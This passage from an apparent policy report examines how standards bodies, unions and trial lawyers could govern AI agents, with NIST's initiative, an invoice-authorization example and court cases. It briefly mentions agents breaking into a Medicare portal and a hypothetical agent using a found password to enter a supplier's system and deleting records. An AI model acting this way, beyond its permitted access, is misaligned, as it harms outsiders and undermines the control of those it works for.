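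Massachusetts itself now uses ASME's standards. The Code of Massachusetts Regulations' *Standards Adopted* generally requires a boiler to meet the standards in effect when it was made. Engineers can update the technical rules more easily than a legislature could, which helps avoid outdated laws like those boiler makers complained about in the 1890s. Using ASME's standards also gives a private committee that includes manufacturers a large influence over public law.

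Insurers also have a continuing role in inspection. Under a 1957 bill in the Maine Legislature, the state would certify boiler insurers' own inspectors as special inspectors. This saves the state money and gives the work to companies that may have to pay for an explosion if they pass a bad boiler. Under the 1838 system, by contrast, steamboat inspectors kept their $5 even if a boiler they had passed exploded.

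AI developers that sell agents nationwide have a similar reason to want one set of rules, but a state may find it harder to write the first strict law for agents than for boilers. An agent that breaks into a computer system leaves no ruins like those from the boiler explosion in Brockton, and an agent may change much sooner after passing a test than a boiler does.

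## Who writes technical standards for agents

Most technical standards for AI agents still have no legal force, like the boiler code before states adopted it. A standards body brings experts together to agree on a common method and publishes it, but it can't inspect or fine companies. It relies on others to make its standards binding. A legislature can write a standard into law, a buyer can put it in a contract, an insurer can make it a condition of coverage, and a court can use it to judge whether a company was careful enough.

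The standards that a standards body writes depend largely on which companies and groups send people to its meetings. The body itself doesn't pay when an agent causes harm, so it has no losses of its own to prevent.

### The American initiative

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, writes guidelines that many companies follow voluntarily. On February 17, 2026, it launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. In *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, NIST said it wanted agents to be "widely adopted with confidence" and warned of "stunted adoption" if people couldn't rely on them. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists three strands:

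- Industry standards: NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps and writes voluntary guidelines that companies can use in their own standards. It also promotes American leadership in international standards bodies.
- Open protocols, the shared rules that let agents and other software exchange messages: NIST looks for obstacles to agents working together, and the National Science Foundation pays for work on the security of open-source projects.
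- Research: NIST studies how agents can prove their identity, and develops security tests that could help consumers compare agents.

In January, NIST published a *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) counts more than 80 substantive replies. In February, NIST released for comment a concept paper on how companies should identify their agents, limit what they may do and record what they did. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the concept paper received over 600 formal responses.

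NIST has since published mostly summaries and advice. In September, NIST (2026) finalized guidelines on protecting access tokens, the pieces of data that let software into an account. Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, continued a series of blog posts on agent identity in October. But in November NIST was still planning its demonstration project, and according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, it had yet to develop a draft project description. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term NIST now often uses for AI.)

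China has moved faster. In June its market regulator approved seven national standards for connecting agents, including ones for identity codes and tool use. An official said the regulator would make the identity-code standards compulsory at a suitable time, according to Fu (2026) in China's *Science and Technology Daily*.

### Three invoices and an agent

Suppose Priya, a bookkeeper at a building company, wants an agent to pay three suppliers. Giving it her password would be quickest, but would also let it open the payroll. Because the log would record every payment as Priya's, nobody could tell from it whether she, the agent or a thief had sent $9,000 to a stranger. *Back to the Future*, a blog post by two NIST engineers that draws on the comments, calls sharing login details "a bad idea in all contexts".

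Existing standards allow a safer method:

1. The company registers the agent under its own identifier and links it to Priya.
2. Priya approves a specific job. The agent may read the three invoices and pay each supplier once, up to $2,000, within the next hour.
3. The company's authorization server gives the agent a signed token that contains these limits. OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets people connect one app to another without sharing a password, governs this step. A newer extension allows limits as detailed as Priya's.
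4. The agent sends the token to the payment system, along with proof that it holds a secret key. A thief who copies only the token can't use it. The system rejects a payment of $2,500, or any payment to a fourth supplier.
5. The log records that the agent paid a supplier $1,850 at 10:42 on Priya's authority.
6. If Priya changes her mind at 10:45, she revokes the agent's authority. A payment system that checks with the server each time will refuse the next payment. Otherwise the token works until the hour is up.

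The limits cap the company's loss but don't improve the agent's judgment. If one of the invoices is a $1,900 forgery, the agent may still pay it. Priya might notice if she had to approve each payment, but the NIST engineers warn that frequent requests cause permission fatigue.

The log also affects who pays for a mistake. Security engineers value such records for "non-repudiation", which means people can't later deny what they authorized. The log helps the building company find its missing $9,000. But a bank could use a similar record to show that a customer had authorized an agent, and Regulation E protects customers only against unauthorized transfers.

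### What the commenters wanted

The Better Identity Coalition, whose members have included large banks and card networks, wanted a reliable way to distinguish customers, agents acting with a customer's permission, and malicious bots. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, it also wanted customers to be able to authorize one task without revealing their main login details, and it wanted records for assigning responsibility afterwards. Banks that were finding agents in customers' accounts by October needed all three capabilities.

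The Cybersecurity Coalition asked NIST to build on existing standards rather than write entirely new ones. It wanted people to be able to review and interrupt what agents do, and opposed "black box" models for important decisions that affect the physical world.

The leading AI developers also welcomed guidance. Their industry body said in the *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) that agents could find unknown flaws in software, but that clear security guidance was necessary to realize agents' full potential. Anthropic (2026) called NIST's questions urgent. Such guidance puts little burden on developers and may reassure customers who are nervous about agents.

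Identity companies stood to gain more directly. In its *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), SpruceID offered its experience building identity systems that others could adapt for agents. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a widely used login standard, warned that people expect finer control over agents than today's identity systems provide.

The Box Commons, a small organization, objected to the agenda itself. Its *Comment on NIST CAISI RFI 2025-0035* (2026) argued that a technically secure agent can still cause catastrophic harm through its behavior. A second submission, *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), proposed that agents pass a behavioral safety certification before they may act in sensitive settings, and that insurers use the results. Certification would address the forged invoice better than an identity check, but good behavior is much harder to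 define than a $2,000 limit.

### Who can afford to take part

Anyone could send NIST a comment for free, and small firms did. Project Navi, for example, proposed a design for agents that write software. But influencing a standard usually takes more than one comment. Suppose a company pays $100,000 for an engineer to spend a quarter of their time on a standard for two years. If the standard brings in $2 million in profit, the company comes out well ahead. A consumer group would pay the same and earn nothing, and a user who would save $5 a year has little reason to read the draft.

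The law firm Pillsbury told its clients that institutions engaging early may help shape standards before those standards influence procurement and supervision. Companies can also write the first draft themselves. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, published *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) on March 20, two weeks before comments on NIST's identity paper closed.

NIST directed its questions mainly at businesses. It asked what companies use agents for and planned listening sessions on what keeps banks, hospitals and schools from adopting AI. The 600 responses therefore show that industry is interested, but they are weak evidence of what people harmed by agents would want.

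### Harms outside the agenda

The identity project focuses on agents that a company runs in its own systems. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, write that the first phase will not address "external agents from untrusted sources", although later phases could include consumers' agents. This focus leaves out the customers' agents that banks and Amazon are blocking, as well as agents like the one that broke into the Medicare portal, which an identity check at login wouldn't have stopped.

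NIST and two security agencies, NSA and CISA, wrote *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to break-ins. It is meant for organizations that train or test highly capable agents. Under these practices, organizations should restrict agents' network access, be able to shut agents down quickly, and give outsiders a way to report incidents. After an incident, they should coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. A company that followed this advice would probably have told Services Australia about the breach sooner than OpenAI did. But the document sets no penalty for ignoring it, and Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that it leaves victims dangerously exposed.

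NIST is unlikely to prioritize smaller harms, such as an agent buying the wrong pump or steering shoppers toward a sponsored brand. In May it presented a plan for guidance on AI misuse and malfunction that would focus on harm to national security and public safety. The center behind the plan concentrates its evaluations on risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work.

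### Certificates and protocols

Companies that want to show they manage AI carefully can already use ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023. It requires an organization to set an AI policy, assign responsibility, assess risks and review the results, and an outside auditor can certify compliance. Suppliers have a good reason to get certified because the certificate helps them answer clients' security questionnaires. But the auditor certifies the organization's procedures, not a particular agent. A certified company could still release an agent without a spending limit if it judged the risk acceptable in its own assessment. AIUC-1, by contrast, requires tests of the agent.

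The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way to connect agents to tools and data. Anthropic released it in 2024 and in December 2025 gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation, which Anthropic founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block under the Linux Foundation. Rivals can adopt the protocol more safely when Anthropic can't change it alone. Anthropic and its rivals all gain when more developers use MCP, and each compulsory safeguard makes it harder to use. The 2025 version left authorization optional and recommended, but did not require, letting a person refuse an agent's use of a tool.

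### The European path

The European Union's AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan. These systems must, for example, keep logs and allow effective human oversight. European standards bodies supply the technical detail in harmonised standards, which they write at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has listed a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. A company can use another method, but must then show that the method satisfies the law.

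The presumption gives companies a much stronger reason to follow a standard than NIST can offer. The standard also has to be strict enough to satisfy the Act, because the Commission can decline to list it. The EU helps cover the costs of taking part for organizations that represent consumers, small businesses and trade unions, although national standards bodies cast the votes.

The standards are late, however. In May 2023 the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to finish them by April 2025. In October 2025 the two bodies adopted special measures to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. The high-risk rules were supposed to apply from August 2, 2026.

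In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the rules until standards and other support were available, with final dates in case these took too long. Companies on the standards committees could then have delayed the rules until those dates by working slowly. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on fixed dates instead. The rules will apply from December 2, 2027, to uses such as hiring and lending, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. An ordinary shopping agent will probably fall outside both groups.

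### Reasonable care or a substitute for law

A voluntary standard can gain force without a new law. Someone who sues a company for carelessness has to show what a careful company would have done, and can point to a published standard. A company that lets its agents share an employee's password will now find it harder to argue that nobody knew this was unsafe. Pillsbury expects NIST's work to influence what buyers demand of suppliers and perhaps what regulators expect of banks. The federal government is also a large buyer, and NIST has agreed to help its central purchasing agency evaluate AI before buying it.

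A court can also require more than an industry's usual practice. In 1932 a US appeals court held the owner of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court decided they should have.

Legislators can limit this kind of scrutiny by making compliance with a standard a legal defense. Under a Texas law in force since January 2026, a company that the attorney general accuses of breaking the state's AI rules can defend itself by showing that it substantially complied with NIST's risk management framework for generative AI or a similar one. The framework helps a company identify and manage risks, but it doesn't set a rule as specific as Priya's $2,000 limit.

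Companies can also cite voluntary standards as a reason not to legislate, much as the Consumer Bankers Association suggested private network rules for agents' purchases. NIST's center is unlikely to push for stricter law, because its duties include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Unlike the boiler code, which had to satisfy the laws of Massachusetts and Ohio, NIST's agent standards don't have to meet any comparable law, so the companies that write them can leave out safeguards that would mainly protect outsiders.

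## What unions ask for and which agents it would restrain

Unlike a standards body, a union can sometimes stop a company from using an agent. When the news organization Politico introduced inaccurate AI reporting tools without its union's permission, the union forced management into arbitration. Management dismantled the tools, according to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026).

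Most people harmed by agents each lose too little to organize, but union members are already organized. Suppose a company replaces 1,000 unionized call-center workers, who each earned $45,000 a year, with an agent whose mistakes cost 20 million customers $5 each a year. The customers lose $100 million in total, more than the workers' $45 million, but each worker has far more at stake, and their union already collects dues, has negotiators and can call a strike. Its members also vote and campaign for candidates.

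But a union can protect its members without making the agent safer. If the company offers generous severance pay, or promises to replace only workers who retire, the union may drop its objections even though customers keep losing $5 each.

Unions are also weak in many of the offices that use software agents. Axios reports that they represented 11.2% of American workers in 2025, compared with about 36% in education and libraries, 4.4% in computer occupations and 1.1% in finance. A bank that hands its paperwork to agents will therefore rarely have to negotiate with a union.

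### The AFL-CIO's campaign

The AFL-CIO, the largest American labor federation, has 63 member unions with nearly 15 million workers. In October 2025 it launched the Workers First Initiative on AI, which combines a set of principles with a program to educate and mobilize workers. AFL-CIO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists eight priorities:

- Bargaining over new technology, with advance notice of job cuts and support for people who lose their jobs.
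- Limits on AI in the workplace, including human review of automated decisions, a right to appeal, tests before and during use, and protection for whistleblowers.
- Consent and payment when AI companies use creative work, voices or likenesses.
- Training programs that unions help to run.
- A role for workers in AI research that taxpayers fund.
- Explanations of AI decisions, a right to override them without retaliation, and liability for systems that harm workers or the public.
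- Government purchasing rules that exclude unsafe AI and require agencies to consult unions first.
- Bans on discriminatory systems, and penalties for using AI to undermine elections.

Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, and Representative Brian Fitzpatrick, a Republican, later urged the Trump administration to build the principles into federal policy and purchasing. In April 2026, AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler said unions would make AI guardrails a key issue in the midterm elections (Ryan, 2026, *Labor To Make AI A Key Issue In Midterms, AFL-CIO Head Says*).

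In a poll the federation released in May, over 90% of working people favored protecting jobs and privacy from AI. According to AFL-CIO's *New Polling*, 94% said workers should know whether AI monitors them, but only 7% of those with jobs said their employer had told them. The federation had an interest in these results, and people often like a safeguard less once they see its drawbacks. Still, question wording can't easily explain the gap between 94% and 7%.

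By early May, 40 organizations had sent Congress a letter asking it to put workers at the center of federal AI law and to set protections that states could add to. The AFL-CIO's technology institute and the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with close ties to unions, helped organize it. The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) records that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, joined after the letter was sent. Two other groups that work on AI safety, Encode AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation, also signed.

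The letter names discrimination, surveillance and lost livelihoods as the dangers. It doesn't propose testing agents or limiting what they can do in computer systems. The main view the safety groups shared with the unions was that Congress should act and leave states free to go further.

### A person in every truck

The Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, want a human operator aboard every self-driving truck. These trucks operate on roads rather than through software tools, but few union proposals put a person so directly in charge of an autonomous system.

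Under one version, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Driving System Commercial Vehicles* (2026), someone with a commercial driver's license would have had to ride in the vehicle, monitor its driving and intervene to prevent anything unsafe or illegal. If the truck carried hazardous materials, that person would have had to sit in the driver's seat. The fine would have started at $1,000 and doubled with each further offense. The bill passed the House 59 to 4 and the Senate 27 to 8, but Governor Jared Polis vetoed it on May 28, 2026, a year after he vetoed a similar one.

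California Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed comparable bills in 2023 and 2024. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles then wrote rules that let companies apply for permits to test and deploy driverless heavy trucks. The Teamsters sued over the rules in August 2026, but within two weeks the truck developers Aurora and Kodiak had approval to begin testing (Lockridge, 2026, *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*).

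The unions have been better at stopping bills than passing them. In 2026, groups tied to the Teamsters and the AFL-CIO helped block bills favorable to driverless vehicles in at least eight states, according to Bloomberg Government's *Push for Driverless Car Legalization Stalls in States Nationwide* (2026). A union can block a bill with the support of just one committee or chamber, but passing a human-operator law also requires a governor's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

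### Jobs or safety

Critics say human-operator rules protect jobs more than they protect other drivers. R Street Institute's *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they're suing to stop it* (2026) calls the union's new course "obstructionist". The rules remove most of the reason to buy a self-driving truck. For example, if the equipment costs $40,000 a year and a driver costs $90,000, replacing the driver saves the owner $50,000 a year, but keeping the driver aboard means paying $40,000 more than before. Lockridge (2024) wrote that California's 2024 bill would have "effectively banned" autonomous trucks.

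Union leaders have also often talked about jobs. After the 2023 veto, the Teamsters' president, Sean O'Brien, accused Newsom of wanting to "give away our jobs in the dead of night", according to Safety+Health's *California governor vetoes bill banning driverless trucks*. Lorena Gonzalez, who leads California's labor federation, estimated then that removing drivers would eliminate 250,000 jobs in the state. In 2026 the Teamsters put the number at about 400,000, according to Bonk (2026), *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks*. The difference suggests that both numbers are rough.

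Gonzalez responded to the veto by calling driverless trucks dangerous and accusing officials of "trading our safety and jobs for increased corporate profits" (Fortune (2023)). A union can sincerely want to protect both safety and jobs. The steamboat engineers of the 1850s wanted government licenses that would protect passengers and keep out cheaper competitors.

The evidence on safety is incomplete. The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association argued that California's 2023 bill would prolong unacceptable dangers on the road, according to NewsNation's *FAQ*. Polis wrote in 2025 that the Colorado bill could delay technology that might make roads safer. The industry's best data come from robotaxis. Waymo researchers reported in 2025 that the company's robotaxis had far fewer injury crashes over 56.7 million miles than human drivers typically have. But a loaded truck takes much longer to stop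 than a car and does most of its driving on highways, so these results may not apply to trucks.

Supporters of human operators can point to an accident in San Francisco in October 2023, when a driverless Cruise car dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another car knocked her into its path. A person aboard would probably have realized that she was under the car. But an operator was aboard the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and investigators found that the operator had been looking at a phone. Watching a machine that almost never makes a mistake is tedious, so people stop paying attention, as they do when an agent asks for too many approvals.

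Colorado's bill did include a way to study the question. The head of the state patrol would have reported on the operator requirement's safety effects by November 2030, and the requirement would have expired in September 2031 unless the legislature renewed it. A union that cared only about jobs would have preferred a permanent rule, although the bill may have needed the expiry date to win votes. The study was also flawed because every truck would have had a person in it. The patrol could have counted how often operators intervened, but it would have had no driverless trucks in Colorado for comparison.

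### A person behind every firing

California's legislature passed a union-backed bill on automated management, SB 7, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. The bill would have barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire people, and required them to tell workers and job applicants when they used such software for employment decisions. Newsom objected that the notice rule covered even "the most innocuous tools", such as basic scheduling software, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Governor Vetoes No Robo Bosses Act*.

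The unions came back with a narrower bill, SB 947. In February 2026 labor leaders from several states also warned Newsom, who many people expect to run for president in 2028, that their support would depend on what he did about AI. Gonzalez said that union members would have little motivation to "walk precincts" for a candidate who ignored the threat to their jobs (The Mendocino Voice's *Union leaders have a message for Newsom* (2026)). On September 30 Newsom signed SB 947 and several other bills, but not all eight that the unions had asked for (Johnson's *On AI, Newsom gives labor only some of what it demanded* (2026)). SB 947 takes effect on July 1, 2027.

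Suppose a warehouse uses an agent to manage its staff, and the agent detects that Maria is packing 20% fewer boxes than last month. The agent is allowed to recommend firing her, but not to fire her itself. If the employer relies mainly on the recommendation, a human reviewer must look for other evidence, such as Maria's evaluations, her work or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer finds that Maria's scanner was broken for two weeks, the employer can't use the recommendation to fire her.

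If the reviewer confirms the recommendation, the employer must give Maria a written notice that it relied mainly on software and that a person checked the result. The notice must name someone she can contact, and she can ask for a description of the data about her that the software used, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026). To comply, the employer has to keep records of what the agent looked at and not allow the agent to send the dismissal.

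Such mistakes do happen. A state Assembly committee cites a company whose AI cameras penalized delivery drivers when other cars cut them off, costing some drivers a bonus.

The legislature weakened the bill before passing it. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that successive versions replaced "worker" with "employee" and dropped "deactivation", ride-hailing companies' term for cutting off a driver. Independent contractors therefore appear to have lost the protection. The legislature also removed workers' right to sue for damages under the bill and left enforcement to the state's labor commissioner and public prosecutors.

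The fine is $500 per violation. A proper review that takes three hours of a manager's time at $60 an hour costs $180. An employer that expects officials to catch one violation in five would expect to pay an average of $100 in fines for each review it skips. The commissioner can also order the employer to take the worker back, which may be a stronger deterrent.

### A clause in a contract

A contract can take effect much sooner than a law. At ZeniMax, a video game company that Microsoft owns, the union won a contract that requires AI to support workers instead of replacing them. Management must also notify the union and negotiate before deploying new AI tools, Axios reports.

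Suppose ZeniMax wanted an agent to test its games for bugs. The clause sets no technical requirements, such as a log or an off switch, but the union could ask for either before the agent starts work. The testers know which bugs automated tools tend to miss, so their requests might be useful. But because the clause leaves the outcome to the two sides, the testers might also accept a poor agent in exchange for a promise of no layoffs.

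The NewsGuild, a union of journalists, has 85 to 90 contracts with AI provisions. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA reached a tentative agreement in May 2026 with tougher limits on AI, this time without a strike, according to People's World's *Voters trust unions over corporations to deal with AI*.

SB 947 makes such contracts more valuable. A union can agree to waive the law for its members if the contract protects them from management by algorithm in some other way, so an employer that finds the law's procedure clumsy has a reason to negotiate a better one.

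### An agent that affects no union member

Now suppose the warehouse has a second agent, which handles supplies. One night it finds a supplier's password in an old email, logs in to the supplier's system to correct an order, and deletes 4,000 customer records by mistake. It has not disciplined or replaced anyone. The unions' demands differ in what they would do about it:

| Purpose of the demand | Examples | Would it restrain the supplies agent? |
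|---|---|---|
| Human approval of decisions about workers | SB 947; appeals over pay, schedules and discipline | No |
| Notice and consultation | The ZeniMax clause; talks before a public agency adopts AI | Only if the agent also changes union members' work |
| Job protection | Human operators in trucks; retraining; limits on replacing teachers | Only by keeping agents out of certain jobs |
| General safety | Tests before and during use; liability for harm to the public; protection for whistleblowers | Yes |

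Tests might have revealed that the agent uses any password it finds, and liability would give the warehouse a reason to restrict the agent's access. The AFL-CIO's principles include both testing and liability, but unions have put less effort into them than into rules for the workplace. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) celebrated five laws that Newsom signed on September 30, which cover firing, layoffs, bathroom surveillance, emotion monitoring, and medical decisions. None requires a company to test an agent that works in its computer systems.

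Unions answer to the members who pay dues, and protecting suppliers' databases would mostly benefit other people.

Some union rules also protect people outside the union, usually by keeping a union member between them and the agent. A California law that the nurses' union sponsored keeps licensed professionals, rather than AI, in charge of clinical decisions. This preserves nurses' authority and gives patients someone who can notice when a recommended dose is ten times too high. Another law, which the Communications Workers of America sponsored, requires businesses to connect customers to a human representative within 15 minutes of a request. The union represents call-center workers and so had jobs to protect, but the law also gives customers a person to talk to if, for example, an agent sends their refund to the wrong account.

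The right to override AI decisions could work the same way. A bookkeeper who can stop a suspicious payment without fear of punishment protects the company and perhaps its customers. But this right would not have helped with the supplies agent, which did its damage at night when nobody was there to override it.

### A powerful and awkward ally

Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, foresaw much of this in early 2025, shortly after OpenAI released its first agents. In *AI Policy & Labor Politics*, he argued that jobs would come to dominate the debate about AI. Voters notice when they or their neighbors lose work and care more about that than about a possible catastrophe, and politicians already know how to campaign on job losses. Other concerns, including safety, could then get little attention.

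Leicht saw three choices for people who want safer AI. They could ally with workers and industries that AI threatens, which would bring votes and might slow AI enough for safety research to catch up. But pro-technology politicians might then dismiss safety as another excuse to block technology. Safety advocates could instead side with those who want to build AI quickly, but they would suffer if voters turned against that side. Or they could stay neutral and offer technical advice to everyone, but then there might be nobody to fight for their proposals.

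Safety advocates tried the first option in 2024, when they sought SAG-AFTRA's support for SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Newsom vetoed the bill. The alliance behind the workers' letter of 2026 is looser, since the safety groups signed a text with little about their own main concern.

California's 2026 session is evidence against Leicht's fear that jobs will crowd out everything else, though it is only one legislature in one year. Johnson reports that Newsom also signed two bills that encourage more monitoring of AI models, as well as more than a dozen to protect children from technology.

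The alliance may be less powerful than Leicht expected, because unions disagree about AI. Construction workers profit from data centers, and spending on building them reached a record $6.5 billion in July 2026. In March, a coalition of 14 construction unions announced a partnership with OpenAI. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic support the American Federation of Teachers in training teachers to use AI. In *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?*, Mills Rodrigo (2026) blames these divisions for labor leaders' reluctance to oppose AI data centers, even though 7 in 10 Americans oppose having them in their area.

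Electricians who build data centers could still support tests for the agents that run in them, since a testing rule needn't stop construction. But some of the country's strongest unions would oppose a safety group that wants to slow AI development by limiting computing power. Construction unions have already fought state proposals to pause data center construction.

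## Which agent harms trial lawyers will take to court

Unions mostly protect their own members, but American trial lawyers can make a living representing strangers. Lawyers who sue companies for injured people usually charge a contingency fee, a share of what the client recovers, often a third. If the client loses, the lawyer gets nothing and usually has to absorb the cost of experts and documents.

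A class action can include people who would never hire a lawyer themselves. One or a few victims sue on behalf of everyone the defendant harmed in the same way, if a judge agrees that the claims are similar enough to decide together. In most American class actions for money, all the victims are included unless they opt out, and the lawyer's fee comes out of what the group wins. This gets around Olson's free-rider problem, because nobody has to recruit the members and no member can avoid paying a share of the fee.

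### What makes a case worth bringing

Suppose an agent's error costs 50,000 people $40 each. They can recover at most $2 million, so a lawyer who takes a third would earn at most about $667,000. If the case costs the lawyer $1.5 million to bring, the lawyer loses more than $800,000 even if the clients recover the full amount.

Suppose an agent's error kills someone, and the family has a 30% chance of winning $5 million. The expected fee is $500,000. If this case costs $300,000, the lawyer can expect to make $200,000.

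Small losses can be worth pursuing if enough people suffer them. With the same 30% chance of success, the $40 case would break even at 375,000 victims. The 20 million users who lost $5 each in the example of Olson's theory would be very attractive clients, since a one-third fee on their $100 million would be $33 million. But a judge has to agree that one defect harmed them all. If one agent buys the wrong pump and another, given different instructions, books a flight for the wrong date, the developer can argue that each case needs its own trial.

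Recent private lawsuits fit this arithmetic. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 complaints filed against OpenAI on October 13 and 14, eight of them by state attorneys general. One of the five private suits is a proposed class action over children's data. The advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its partners brought the other four for individuals. Tech Justice Law (2026) says its cases include the death of a 15-year-old and harm to people's mental health. In another suit, parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to reduce the medicine keeping her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). These cases involve severe harm to particular people, and mostly concern what a chatbot said.

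### Four obstacles

Many users of agents can't join a class action because they accepted an arbitration clause. Arbitration is a private alternative to court, and since 2011 the US Supreme Court has let companies use these clauses to make each customer bring a claim alone, which few people would do to recover $40. But courts don't enforce every clause. A federal judge refused to send a dispute over xAI's SuperGrok subscriptions to arbitration because the notice on the sign-up page wasn't conspicuous enough, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

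Outsiders generally aren't bound by terms they never accepted, but they may be unable to sue for carelessness if they lost only money. In 2019 California's highest court ruled that businesses near a huge gas leak couldn't recover the income they lost when residents moved away. Hotels could similarly be unable to recover lost income if an agent knocked a booking website offline for a day. People whose data an agent copied may also have to show that the copying harmed them. In 2021 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the claims of 6,332 people whom a credit bureau had wrongly flagged as possible terrorists, because the bureau had not sent their reports to anyone.

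Victims also have to prove what caused the harm. OpenAI has asked a court to dismiss a lawsuit over a shooting at Florida State University, saying it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). An agent's log might show which command deleted a file, but the developer or its customer usually holds the log.

Finally, it may be unclear whom to sue. A user gave the instruction, a business may have set up the agent, and a developer trained the model, so each can blame the others. Competition Policy International's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) called the question "wide open" in June. Lotz's *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (2026) explains that under a California law signed in 2025, defendants can't escape liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own. The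 law still leaves courts to decide which of the three should pay.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already traveled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days. It also linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied for a refund. An airline employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Air Canada refused to pay.

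In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), a small claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages, over inaccurate information from its chatbot. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and ruled that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

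A lawyer taking a third of those damages would have earned about C$217, and Moffatt had no lawyer. The case was practical without one because the tribunal charged only C$125 in fees and didn't need an oral hearing. But it took 15 months, and the award went only to Moffatt.

The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a chatbot that gave wrong information but took no action. Rivers's reasoning would help a customer if an airline's own agent booked the wrong flight, because the airline chose that software. It would help less if the customer had used their own agent.

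### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software. All of them rejected him, and one rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. In 2023 he sued Workday, rather than the employers, for discrimination.

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the main claims against Workday continue. In law, an agent is a person or company that acts for someone else, and federal discrimination laws cover an employer's agents. Lin's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) held that Workday could be an agent in this sense if employers had handed it the job of rejecting applicants or moving them forward. It made no difference that software did the work. Lin rejected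 the separate theory that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley had not shown that it found workers for employers.

Lin tested Workday's position by imagining a vendor that designs its software to reject graduates of historically Black colleges, without the knowledge of the employers who use it. If the vendor couldn't be liable as an agent, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

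In May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval to a nationwide group claim for applicants aged 40 or over (Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025)). Unlike an ordinary class action, this type of age claim includes only people who choose to join, and more than 15,000 have. On March 6, 2026, Judge Lin ruled that applicants may challenge screening that disproportionately harms older people even if the harm was unintended, according to HR Dive (2026). She dismissed some California claims but allowed them after the plaintiffs revised their complaint, as Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports.

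On November 10, Workday asked Lin to break up the age-discrimination group and to refuse wider classes that it says would include millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's summary of the filings shows how hard it may be to prove causation. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000 people, and that applicants reported the same results at the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature as at nearly 500 that had not. Lin will hear the arguments on March 9, 2027, and no court has decided whether the software discriminated.

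Mobley's case comes closer to involving an autonomous agent than Moffatt's does, because Mobley alleges that Workday's software rejected people automatically. Workday says that recruiters made the decisions. Either way, the software sorts applications and doesn't plan its own steps. Lin's reasoning about delegated work would apply well to a more autonomous agent, but it relies on the wording of discrimination laws and may not extend to a claim over a wrong payment. Discrimination laws also make a losing employer pay the winner's legal fees, so a lawyer can afford to bring a claim for a modest sum.

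### The Hugging Face break-in

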